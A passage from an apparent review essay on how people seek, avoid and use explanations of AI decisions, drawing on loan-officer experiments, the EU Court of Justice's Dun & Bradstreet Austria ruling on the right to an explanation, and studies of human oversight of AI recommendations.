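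A less damning account also fits the results. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment wanted to know who would repay, and they may have thought an explanation about race would not help with that. Participants on the flat bonus could not earn any more, so they were free to pursue an interest in fairness. On this account, the first group ignored the explanation because it seemed useless, not because they wanted to stay ignorant. Researchers could test this by offering people a few cents to open it. Those who merely saw no use in the explanation would accept, while those who feared what it would show would demand more.

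### Moral wiggle room

Economists had already seen people avoid inconvenient facts in simpler games. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, questioned whether generosity in experiments shows that people care about good outcomes for others. They thought that some people might be generous only when they had no excuse not to be. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, describes the game they used. One player chooses between two options, and the choice determines what both players earn. The payoffs follow one of two tables, here combined into one:

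| Choice | First table: chooser / other player | Second table: chooser / other player |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

When players knew that the first table applied, 74 percent gave up a dollar and chose B, so that the other player got $5. In another version, players knew only that the tables were equally likely, but they could click a button to find out for free which one applied. Forty-four percent did not click, and 86 percent of those chose A. Among the players who clicked and found that the first table applied, 25 percent chose A.

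Some players probably did not click because they did not care about the other person. Option A always pays the chooser more, so a purely selfish player learns nothing useful from the button. But if only those players had skipped it, the share of fair choices under the first table would have stayed at 74 percent. Instead it fell to about 48 percent (75 percent of the 56 percent who clicked, plus 14 percent of the 44 percent who did not). About a quarter of the players, then, would have been fair if they had known the facts, but took the extra dollar when they could avoid knowing them. The researchers called this "moral wiggle room", the freedom to be selfish without having to see oneself as selfish. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the finding with a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations.

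Chan's participants who were paid for repayment could likewise follow the AI, keep their best chance of a dollar and leave the explanation closed. But some of them had just read that the AI might use demographics, so their ignorance was less complete. The button in the older game also revealed how the choice would affect another person's earnings, whereas Chan's explanation revealed why the AI had rated a borrower as it did. Participants could see without opening it that following the AI would deny that borrower a loan.

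Spiekermann and Weiss suggest a more charitable reading of the older game. Some people may sincerely believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are sure that someone will otherwise lose out. A player who leaves the button alone then isn't looking for an excuse, because she thinks she has done nothing wrong. A loan officer could likewise believe that checking the AI for discrimination is the job of whoever approved it. But Spiekermann himself maintains that people have a duty to find out morally important facts when doing so is easy, and here it takes only one click.

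He also argues that people often avoid such facts without realising it, and do so more easily in groups. An officer whose colleagues never open explanations will find it easier to believe they contain nothing worth knowing. An experiment in which each participant decides alone could therefore underestimate how much officers avoid explanations in an office.

Drawing attention to fairness may make avoidance worse. Vu, a researcher on wilful ignorance, writes that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and so gives them more reason not to look. She suggests making the ethical option the default or putting less moral pressure on people, though she says the latter needs more systematic testing. The gap of about 10 points in Chan's experiment appeared when fairness was prominent, which fits Vu's argument. If a bank labels a button "Check this decision for discrimination", the label could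 discourage officers whose bonuses give them a reason not to know from clicking it.

### What people did when they saw the bias

The explanations that mentioned race and gender showed that the AI rated non-White and female borrowers as riskier. Participants who saw this were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Chan also reports this as a 40.6 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 percent. Participants had also estimated how the borrowers would perform, with pay that depended on their accuracy, and controlling for these estimates did not change the result. So they overrode the AI mainly because they objected to how it had reached its rating, rather than because they had stopped believing it.

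About three quarters still went along with the AI. Some may have needed the dollar or distrusted the high-risk borrower for other reasons. Others may have persuaded themselves that the rating was fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow in which pairs of people folded letters at pay rates that everyone knew were arbitrary. The better-paid person in each pair divided the pair's earnings, then those of two strangers in the same position. On average, these people favoured the better-paid stranger, although they had nothing to gain from it. People who had never had their own money at stake divided the strangers' earnings equally. Similarly, a loan officer who is made to read that race counted against an applicant could still excuse the decision by coming to think that the AI is simply following the statistics.

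Together, the two main results give an estimate of how much it matters when loan officers decline explanations. Suppose that 100 officers use a biased system, and that those who decline its explanation would have reacted to it as Chan's participants did. If 55 decline, as in the experiment, officers accept about four biased recommendations that they would have overridden after reading the explanation (55 × 0.074). The extra avoidance caused by the bonus accounts for less than one of these (8.8 × 0.074 ≈ 0.65), so ordinary lack of interest would let through more biased recommendations than wilful ignorance. But people who avoid an explanation because they expect it to sway them would probably react more strongly than average if they read it, so this calculation may understate the effect of wilful ignorance.

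### Punishing people who chose not to know

Participants could also punish other people who had followed the AI for their own gain. For each cent they gave up, they could take a dollar from the other person's bonus, up to $10. They decided separately for someone who knew that the AI took race into account, someone who did not know, and someone who could have found out but chose not to.

On average, they took 13.3 percent of the earnings of people who had been paid for loans being repaid and had accepted a biased recommendation. This penalty was fairly mild, since taking everything would have cost them only ten cents. It was 51 percent higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the recommendation.

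This counts against the charitable reading, because many participants evidently thought the person should have looked. It also suggests that choosing not to know works better as an excuse to oneself than to others, at least when others know about the choice. A bank could reveal that choice by recording which explanations its officers open. But officers might then open more of them just for the record, and opening one would no longer show that the officer wanted the information.

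### Small bonuses and online loan officers

Chan's participants could gain at most a dollar by following the AI. A real loan officer may have a larger bonus or a promotion at stake, which would give him more reason to avoid an explanation. But he may also want one in case he faces an audit, a discrimination lawsuit or an applicant who demands to know why the bank turned her down. The experiment is good evidence that even a small incentive can reduce the demand for explanations, but we can infer little from it about how large the effect would be in a bank. A random draw also determined whose answers counted, so each participant had only a small chance of affecting a borrower and may have cared less about both the rating and the reasons for it.

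According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), professional loan officers in a field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. This is consistent with Chan's result, because being encouraged to question a recommendation is different from freely choosing whether to open an explanation. It suggests that an employer's instructions could offset some of the bonus's effect.

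### Putting a price on an explanation

Discrimination may not be the only reason people don't open explanations. They may also misjudge how useful an explanation would be. Chan's second experiment left fairness out and measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Each participant predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and an accurate prediction improved the chance of a bonus. An AI had labelled the borrower "high risk", and participants could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main feature behind the label.

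Chan used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to measure how much participants would pay for an explanation. Asking them directly would have invited them to understate the amount, as buyers do when they haggle. Under this method, a participant names the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as that price, she buys the explanation at the price drawn, not at her own bid. Otherwise she keeps her money and gets no explanation.

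Under these rules, a participant does best by bidding exactly what the explanation is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 30 cents. If she bids 50 cents and the computer draws 40, she pays 10 cents too much. If she bids 10 cents and the computer draws 20, she misses the chance to buy it for 10 cents less than it is worth to her. A bid of 30 cents avoids both mistakes. The method works only if participants understand this, and most people are not used to bidding.

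Chan (2025) registered this experiment as *Value of AI Explanations*, with 1,000 planned participants. He divided the value of an explanation into three parts: satisfying curiosity, giving people a sense of control when they evaluate a prediction, and helping them predict better. To separate these parts, he varied when buyers would see the explanation. Buyers in the Before groups saw it before making their final prediction. Those in the After groups saw it only once they could no longer change their prediction, so it could not affect their bonus.

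Each participant bid twice and, before the second bid, read a private note about a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Such gaps usually mean that the person was dismissed, and the AI had learned from data in which this was true. But this borrower had spent the two years on an accredited training programme.

| When the buyer sees the explanation | Bid without the note | Bid with the note |
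|---|---|---|
| After the prediction | Curiosity | Curiosity |
| Before the prediction | Curiosity and a sense of control | Curiosity, a sense of control and a better prediction |

The After groups' bids come closer than any click rate to showing how much people will pay to satisfy their curiosity, because a buyer who has already made her prediction gains nothing else from the explanation, except perhaps the satisfaction of learning whether she reasoned well. She would probably pay something, since Golman and colleagues found that people want answers they cannot use. But neither Chan's abstract nor the institute's account of the study reports these bids.

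### Why the note should have raised the bids

The note and the explanation are worth more together than apart. Suppose a correct prediction earns $1, borrowers labeled "high risk" default 70 percent of the time, and the main reason for the label is equally likely to be the employment gap or heavy debts. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as in the experiment.

Without the note, the participant should predict a default whatever reason the explanation gives. She will be right 70 percent of the time with or without the explanation, so seeing it doesn't raise her expected bonus.

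The note makes the explanation useful. If the gap was the main reason for the label, the AI mistook a student for someone who had lost her job, and the applicant's true risk of default might be only 30 percent. If the debts were the main reason, the note doesn't matter and the risk is still 70 percent. A participant with only the note can't tell which case applies. The average risk is now 50 percent, so she will be right only half the time. With the explanation, she can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and she will be right 70 percent of the time either way. The explanation is now worth 20 cents to her (0.70 − 0.50, times $1).

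Instead, participants who had no guidance bid 25.6 percent less for the explanation after reading the note. Other participants saw a short reasoning aid that took them through the two cases, one in which the explanation identifies the gap and one in which it identifies something else. Their bids rose by 23.7 percent.

Economists call the mistake a failure of contingent reasoning. To value the explanation correctly, people have to imagine each form it could take and work out what they would do in response. Many apparently skip this step. They may feel that they have already learned what they needed to know about the borrower from the note, and so need the explanation less.

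The note always came second, so the fall may have other causes. The explanation may have lost its novelty by the second bid, or the note may have satisfied some of the participants' curiosity by clearing up the most puzzling fact in the borrower's file. A fall of the same size in the After groups would support these causes, because there the note could not make the explanation more useful. They cannot account for the difference between people with and without the aid, because both groups read the note second and Chan assigned the aid at random. The aid pointed out that the explanation could matter, so it may have worked partly by suggesting which answer the researcher wanted. Showing a third group a neutral text of the same length would help to rule that out.

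A bank may find this error harder to notice than wilful ignorance, because it affects officers who mean well. Officers add most when they have information the AI lacks, such as why an applicant stopped working for two years, yet Chan's results suggest that they want its explanation less in these cases. An explanation can also be useful even if officers bid little for it, so a company that measures demand by what its staff will pay for or click on could abandon a feature that would have improved their decisions.

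### When the bank prefers not to know

The same incentives can affect the people who choose which AI system to buy. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *D^3 Associates Spotlight Series*, Chan says that people may prefer black-box systems because opacity can protect them from scrutiny or responsibility. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies and government agencies, which make decisions on behalf of the public. Other people bear much of the harm when those decisions are inaccurate or biased, so these organizations have reason to resist transparency even if nobody in them has bad intentions.

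The paper's example is Amazon, which trained a hiring algorithm on its own past decisions, ostensibly to reduce bias against women. Because those decisions were biased, the algorithm was too. One decision about how to build a system had replaced many separate biased judgments by recruiters. A manager who avoided asking how the algorithm worked could have believed the problem was solved.

Making more explanations available will not help much if people avoid them on purpose. Chan suggests requiring explanations in some cases, or giving auditors access to them, so that discovering bias does not depend on the person who profits from it. If people instead undervalue explanations, the remedy is different, such as training or an aid that appears while the officer is deciding. A bank could use both approaches. It could send every explanation that lists race or gender to an auditor, and when an officer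 adds a note about an applicant's employment gap, the screen could show whether the gap had affected the rating.

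## People who are refused: job-seekers, customers and the right to an explanation

Chan's loan officers could protect a bonus by not opening the explanation. The person they turn down has more to gain from reading it, because she may be able to get the decision changed. A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with an Austrian customer, whom the court papers call CK, after an automated check by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK spent years trying to find out why the system had scored her poorly.

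### What she asked for and what she got

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her any more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the later ruling on her case by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this explanation did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score.

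The company sent CK nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, ruled that the company had done enough. She therefore challenged the ruling in Vienna's administrative court.

The little information CK had received did not fit the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his advisory opinion to the Court of Justice, Richard de la Tour (2024) points out that the company's information showed a particularly high credit rating, while the refusal was based on a profile that classed her as unable to afford even €10 a month. Someone who was merely curious about their credit rating might have been satisfied with that information, but CK had reason to doubt it because the operator had turned her down.

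The Vienna court's expert said CK would need the personal data that the company had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to disclose at least 25 comparable profiles of other people. If a woman of the same age in the same street had a much better score, for example, CK could ask what made the difference.

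### What the court said she was owed

In February 2025, more than five years after the first Austrian ruling, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a system works and of its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the rating she saw, the company has to explain the difference too.

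The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose the company told her that two more years at her current address would have raised her score above the operator's limit for a contract. But if she suspected discrimination, that answer could be true and still mislead her, since being a man might have raised her score too. She would also need to know whether the company had used her sex, so the duty to reveal which data it used matters as much as an example like this.

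CK may be able to follow an explanation without being able to check it. A specialist could have used the expert's package to recalculate her score, but a short, plain account has to be taken largely on trust. To address part of this problem, the court ruled that a company must give any information it believes contains trade secrets or other people's data to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could therefore no longer apply its rule that a trade secret generally defeats a request.

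The court saw explanations mainly as a means of redress. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, and the judges held that these rights would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for the decision. They did not discuss why CK persisted. She may have wanted the contract, a correct credit record or an admission that the company had treated her badly. The surveys described earlier found that people care more about explanations when more is at stake, but the monthly fee is a poor measure of CK's stake, since a bad credit assessment can affect more than one contract.

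### What people want reasons for

People with no decision of their own to contest also connect explanations with redress. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops that Google and the market research firm Ipsos held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. After an hour's introduction to AI, participants discussed scenarios about stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scores and law enforcement. In each, an organisation was choosing between three systems, and the more accurate ones offered less explanation, oversight or opportunity to appeal.

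Participants wanted explanations so that they could spot mistakes, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and challenge the result. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American said. Another pointed out that the explanation might show there was nothing to appeal against. Many people with low credit scores would have no error to correct, but would still want to know how to raise the score. A British participant said an explanation could likewise tell job applicants which criteria they had failed to meet.

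Some German participants worried about never escaping a bad rating. One said that an applicant can now try three institutions, which may apply different criteria. If they all used the same AI, the participant said, someone could apply a thousand times and be refused every time, and without reasons could not even prepare better for the next application.

Others valued explanations as a sign of respect. People also objected to having to accept a machine's verdict without question, and one complaint in the workshops was that a credit-scoring system that gave no reasons was "too authoritarian". A few participants gave reasons closer to curiosity. They described themselves as analytical people who need to know how things work, or feared that doctors would stop learning about strokes if a system gave diagnoses without explaining them.

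The workshops show that these motives exist, but Woodruff and colleagues do not count how many people gave each reason, so we cannot tell which is most common. Participants may also have talked about appeals partly because some systems in the scenarios offered them.

Several participants said that a system with 95 percent accuracy would be little comfort to the other five percent. People who are refused have even more reason to worry than that figure suggests. If 9,000 of 10,000 loan applicants would repay and 1,000 would default, a system that judges 95 percent of each group correctly will refuse 450 of those who would repay and 950 of those who would default. About 32 percent of the 1,400 people refused would have repaid, although the system is wrong about only 5 percent of all applicants.

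Many of the refusals are therefore mistakes, so a refused applicant's request for reasons is useful to anyone checking the system. But these requests can only reveal mistaken refusals, because the 50 people who got a loan and will default have no reason to complain.

### Why some people saw no need

Other participants saw no need for an explanation when the reason was obvious, when they already knew it, or when they would not expect a human to explain the same decision. Their examples included parking fines, running a red light and line calls in sport. But one German participant assumed that the photograph of the badly parked car was completely accurate. A driver whose number plate the camera had misread would know why she got the fine but would still want to see the evidence.

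Some people trusted a system that was usually right, and others doubted that they would understand its reasons. One American did not want to accept results from deep learning, a kind of AI that is especially hard to explain, without hearing how the system had reached them. When discussing credit scores, however, the same person preferred the most accurate system, because they might not understand an explanation and could still appeal and talk to someone about the score. People who say they want an explanation may partly want a person who will listen and can change the result.

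### What job-seekers and pensioners asked

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let people ask their own questions, whereas the workshops had people choose from three ready-made systems. The researchers interviewed 24 people who knew little about AI. Twelve heard about an algorithm designed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work from details such as age, education and nationality. Counsellors at Austria's public employment agency would have used the predictions to choose support for job-seekers, but the agency never put the algorithm to use, and the project stopped in 2021 after objections about privacy. The other twelve heard about a wristband for older people that raises the alarm after a fall and records how they sleep, move and eat.

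Participants imagined voting in a small referendum on whether to adopt the system. They first had half an hour to question the interviewer. Halfway through, they received a list of questions that AI developers and designers had suggested for an earlier study.

Participants asked nearly 400 questions. Almost half concerned technical matters, but many of these came up only after people had seen the list, so the total overstates how much they wanted to know about the technology. What they asked also depended heavily on the system:

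| Question | Employment algorithm | Wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does it take into account, and why? | 28 | 3 |
| How will it be introduced and tested? | 13 | 6 |
| How will it affect relations between people? | 13 | 1 |
| How do you operate it? | 1 | 30 |
| What can it do? | 4 | 30 |

People asked 18 questions about the system's purpose, most of them about the employment algorithm. Schmude and colleagues use an alarm clock to show how these questions differ from questions about how a system works. The clock buzzes because a circuit has closed, but also because its owner wants enough time before work. A job-seeker can likewise ask how an algorithm calculates her score, or what the agency hopes to achieve by scoring her.

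The researchers conclude that people ask about a system's purpose when they think it is risky, and about its operation when they think it is safe. Participants saw the wristband as useful and low in risk, and eleven of the twelve voted for it. The vote on the employment algorithm was five in favour and six against, with one abstention. But the conclusion rests largely on comparing two very different products. Anyone who might wear a wristband needs to know whether it is waterproof, whereas a job-seeker doesn't operate the algorithm. Participants were also critical of the employment agency, and distrust of an institution can make people ask about its motives whatever technology it uses.

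After the explanations, nine people were more confident in their vote, but only four felt they understood the system better. Six felt they understood it less well, and thirteen reported no change. A drop may be a good sign, because one job-seeker realised only during the conversation that they did not understand the algorithm. The study had no comparison group, so half an hour of thinking about the vote could have raised confidence without any explanations.

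Some answers gave people grounds to object. One counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the algorithm, learned that it was also a proxy for where a job-seeker lives, and called that discriminatory. A job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis and asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?"

Nobody in the study had received a bad score, however, and half of the employment group were counsellors, who would have used the algorithm rather than been scored by it. Voters would naturally ask about a system's purpose. Participants asked only six questions about how either system would handle a particular case, though several people wanted to know about their own. Someone who had just lost a training place because of her score would probably ask about her own case first.

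A few participants said they would probably not care about the system even if it were used on them, some because they were not interested and others because they thought their opinion would make no difference. One job-seeker believed that the algorithm served the agency's interests, not those of people like them. This resembles the finding that people who distrust the system avoid medical information more. An agency that received few requests for explanations could easily conclude that people were satisfied when they were in fact resigned.

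### How redress and respect differ from curiosity

Participants in the self-driving-car experiments could not use the explanation to change anything, so redress was not a motive for wanting one. That made curiosity and anxiety easier to study, but it limits what we can conclude about people whom a system has refused. An applicant with a week left to appeal may not care how credit scoring works and still insist on an explanation. In Sharot and Sunstein's terms, she values the explanation for what she can do with it.

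A false explanation may satisfy a curious reader, but it is more likely to cause problems for someone who acts on it. A refused loan applicant, for example, may pay off the wrong debt and be refused again. People who want redress therefore have a stronger reason to care whether an explanation is true, and they can sometimes find out.

The wish for respect is harder to observe. Someone may feel that a bank owes her its reasons for refusing her, be content when it offers them, and never open the document that contains them. Counting clicks would not detect this wish. A bank could also exploit the wish by sending a courteous letter that justifies the refusal without explaining it.

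Woodruff and colleagues describe discussions in which fear and anger at the thought of a system wrongly judging people, and leaving them no way out, went together with a demand for reasons. This is a fear of being powerless, whereas theories of avoidance concern fear of what an explanation will reveal. A refused applicant can have both. Neither study measured curiosity or anxiety, so we can't tell from them how strong these are compared with the wish for redress. An experiment could give a better idea by denying people a small bonus, allowing only half of them to appeal, and recording who opens the explanation. If more people opened it when they could appeal, the difference would show how much the chance of redress adds to curiosity as a reason to look.

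### A right that begins with a request

European law requires companies to tell people about automated decisions of this kind even if they do not ask, but Article 15 gave CK a right to information only on request. To use it, she had to know that a credit agency had scored her and which company to ask. Her case shows how far one customer was prepared to go, but not how many refused customers ask. To measure that, a regulator would have to compare the number of requests with the number of refusals, and find out how many people knew that a system had scored them.

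Article 22, as it stood at the time of the judgment, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

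A lender cannot always avoid these rules by having an employee sign off each refusal. Richard de la Tour recalls that in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score already counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even when a human makes the final decision, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies on agentliability-eu.pages.dev. The organisation that uses the system, rather than the one that built it, must provide the explanation. High-risk uses include employment and creditworthiness checks, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

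Probably no one can rely on Article 86 in December 2026. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August, and *Article 113*, which sets out its timetable, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the EU amended the Act in July, and the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk will now apply to uses such as hiring and credit only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 therefore seems to be in force but does not yet seem to cover any systems, although a refused borrower could argue that the Act already names credit checks in its list of high-risk uses. Unless a court accepts that argument, a borrower whom a loan officer turns down before December 2027 will have to use the GDPR and show that the officer relied heavily on the score.

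## Whether explanations improve oversight: two decision-support experiments

A borrower can use an explanation only after she has been refused a loan. The loan officer who checks the decision could stop a mistake earlier, if the explanation helps him notice it. In two experiments, researchers gave explanations to people who had the final say and recorded which AI recommendations they followed.

### Predicting which students would drop out

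In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The stated aim was to direct extra help to the students who needed it most. For each of 15 students, participants saw a table of grades, credits, family background and tuition debts. They recorded their own prediction, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final choice. Collecting both answers let the researchers see when the AI had changed someone's mind.

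The analysis covers 283 people in four groups. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The other three also saw how much each fact about the student had counted toward the prediction, shown by red and green highlighting in the table, a bar chart or written text. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73 percent. The researchers had weakened it to give people mistakes to catch, because simple models had been right more than 95 percent of the time.

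In 44.8 percent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. This figure probably includes the group that had no explanation to read, since it fits the median time of 5.9 seconds for all final choices. It is therefore weaker evidence of how people treat explanations than it seems.

The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling readers to pick the wrong answer. Of the 137 people in that round of the study, all of whom had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed the instruction or did not follow it. The test was harsh because the instruction appeared with the easiest of the 15 students. Every participant had already judged that student correctly and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. A few may have read the instruction and taken it for a mistake. The test also didn't measure how carefully people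 read when the AI disagreed with them.

The timings suggest that participants paid more attention when the AI disagreed with them. They took only about 54 percent as long over the final choice when it agreed, though some of the extra time after disagreement must have been spent deciding whether to switch rather than reading. Similarly, people in the second self-driving-car experiment opened fewer explanations after agreement about property damage.

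People almost never changed their answer after the AI had agreed with them (0.68 percent of cases). So when a participant and the AI made the same mistake, it nearly always remained in the final answer.

### What the human check added

The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.5 percent to 72.3 percent. But they would have been right 73 percent of the time if they had simply accepted every prediction, so on average their checking added nothing to the AI's accuracy.

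People caught some of the AI's errors. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 66 percent of the time. But they also kept their answer 52 percent of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. The AI was right in most of the disagreements, so the good advice people rejected roughly offset the errors they caught. The researchers' figures imply that the advice led people to correct about 440 wrong answers and abandon about 200 right ones.

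A human check can be worthwhile even if average accuracy stays the same. A university might accept a few more ordinary errors if its staff caught the predictions that were unfair to students from poor families. The researchers counted all errors equally, so their results don't show whether people would catch such unfair predictions. Participants also could not learn which advice to distrust, because the researchers never told them which answers were right.

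Slower choices were not more accurate either. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for those that took more than twenty seconds. Hard cases probably took longer, so this doesn't show that rushing improves accuracy. But it does suggest that a bank could not judge how well its officers check decisions by timing how long an explanation stays on their screens.

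### What changed people's minds

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9 percent of the time. Compared with no explanation, the written text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the bar chart by 4.9, while highlighting had no significant effect. If 36 percent of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 means that 79 percent would switch with the text. That is about twice as many, so Spillner and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe people as 6.5 times "as likely" to switch. The estimate for text is also very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 21.7.

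Text had much less effect on people who had experience with AI. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

| Participants | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| No AI experience, written text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, written text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without AI experience who read the text followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. The text persuaded them but hardly helped them judge whether the advice was right. People with more experience were less likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers described these subgroups without testing the differences between them, so the odd result for bar charts may well be due to chance.

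Participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice may therefore help them reject bad advice but also lead them to reject some good advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), asking people to decide first was one of three designs that reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although participants liked these designs less.

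The whole analysis is exploratory, because Spillner and colleagues set out to study trust and looked for these patterns only after they saw how quickly people were deciding. Some of the difference between formats may also come from the use of two different AIs. The highlighting came from the first round of the study, in which the researchers fixed the predictions in advance and then created explanations to fit them. The text and the bar chart came from the second round, which used a real model.

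### Screening proposals for a health challenge

Unlike predictions of whether a student will drop out, many decisions that people make with an AI's help can't be checked against a record. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied one such decision in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures, had received proposals for a challenge on fair access to health care. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether to advance 48 of these proposals to the next stage.

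Evaluators worked with no AI, with only a recommendation to pass or reject, or with a recommendation and written reasons. The recommendations came from GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. The reasons did not reveal how the model had reached its verdict, so they were closer to a justification than an explanation. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier working paper by the same team, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, points out that the model generated its verdict and its reasons by the same process of predicting plausible text.

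According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on the study by the consultancy Okoone, evaluators in both AI groups agreed with the AI about 75 percent of the time. Evaluators without AI, who never saw the model's verdicts, matched them 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. The screening decisions were therefore difficult, and the AI's recommendations strongly influenced evaluators.

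Overall agreement was about the same with and without reasons, but the working paper shows that reasons mattered for one kind of recommendation. When the AI recommended rejecting a proposal on criteria that depend on personal judgment, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Reasons made no difference when it recommended passing a proposal, or when it recommended rejection on criteria that evaluators could check against facts. The reasons thus had the most influence where people were least able to check them. The 72 evaluators with ties to MIT Solve, whom the researchers classed as experts, were as susceptible as the 156 volunteers from outside.

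The researchers counted errors by comparing evaluators' decisions with those of four human experts. Okoone reports that evaluators who saw reasons passed fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but turned down "substantially" more that the experts would have advanced. Overall accuracy can stay the same despite such a shift. In an invented example, one group of evaluators passes 15 weak proposals out of 100 and rejects 15 good ones, while another passes 10 weak ones and rejects 20 good ones. Both groups are right 70 percent of the time, but the second group's errors may do more harm, because a good proposal rejected at a first screening is usually lost, while later reviewers can still reject a weak one that passes.

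The 2025 paper reports that both AI groups made better decisions than evaluators without AI, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons. It is therefore unclear whether a recommendation with reasons is better than no AI. In both versions, though, the reasons made people more likely to follow the recommendations without improving their decisions.

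An "error" in this experiment means a disagreement with four experts, and nobody knows which of the rejected proposals would have worked. If the experts were too generous, some of the extra rejections were correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence that written reasons lead people to reject more proposals than that they lead people to make worse decisions.

Some evaluators did seem to use the reasons to check the AI. Mouse tracking showed that those who clicked more on a recommendation to reject on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with reasons. They may have found a flaw by looking closely, or they may have already doubted the recommendation and looked for grounds to justify their doubt.

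### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

An explanation can affect a decision by informing the reader or by merely persuading her. An informative explanation gives her something to test, such as a figure she can compare with the file, so that she follows good advice more often and bad advice less often. If the explanation merely persuades her, she becomes more willing to follow advice whether it is good or bad.

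A little arithmetic shows why the difference is easy to miss. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − w),

where a is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, r is how often people follow the right ones and w is how often they follow the wrong ones. Take an AI that is right 73 percent of the time, and suppose that people follow 80 percent of its right recommendations and 60 percent of its wrong ones. They will be right 69 percent of the time. The table adds two imaginary explanations.

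| Explanation | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Errors caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 40% | 69% |
| One that persuades | 90% | 70% | 30% | 74% |
| One that informs | 90% | 50% | 50% | 79% |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by nearly five points, although people catch fewer of the AI's errors. As long as an AI is right more often than wrong, a company can improve its results just by persuading staff to agree with the AI. The company might then report that explanations had strengthened oversight when they had weakened it. To detect this, it would have to record separately how often staff follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice.

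Explanations can persuade people without informing them. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues gave some users of a nutrition app "placebic" explanations, which were worded as reasons but gave no information. These users trusted the app about as much as users who got real explanations, though only 30 people took part. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations helped no more than displaying the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

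Both studies predate today's fluent language models, but a newer experiment points to the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict who earned above a certain income or which pupils would pass a course. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, which made it hard to skip.

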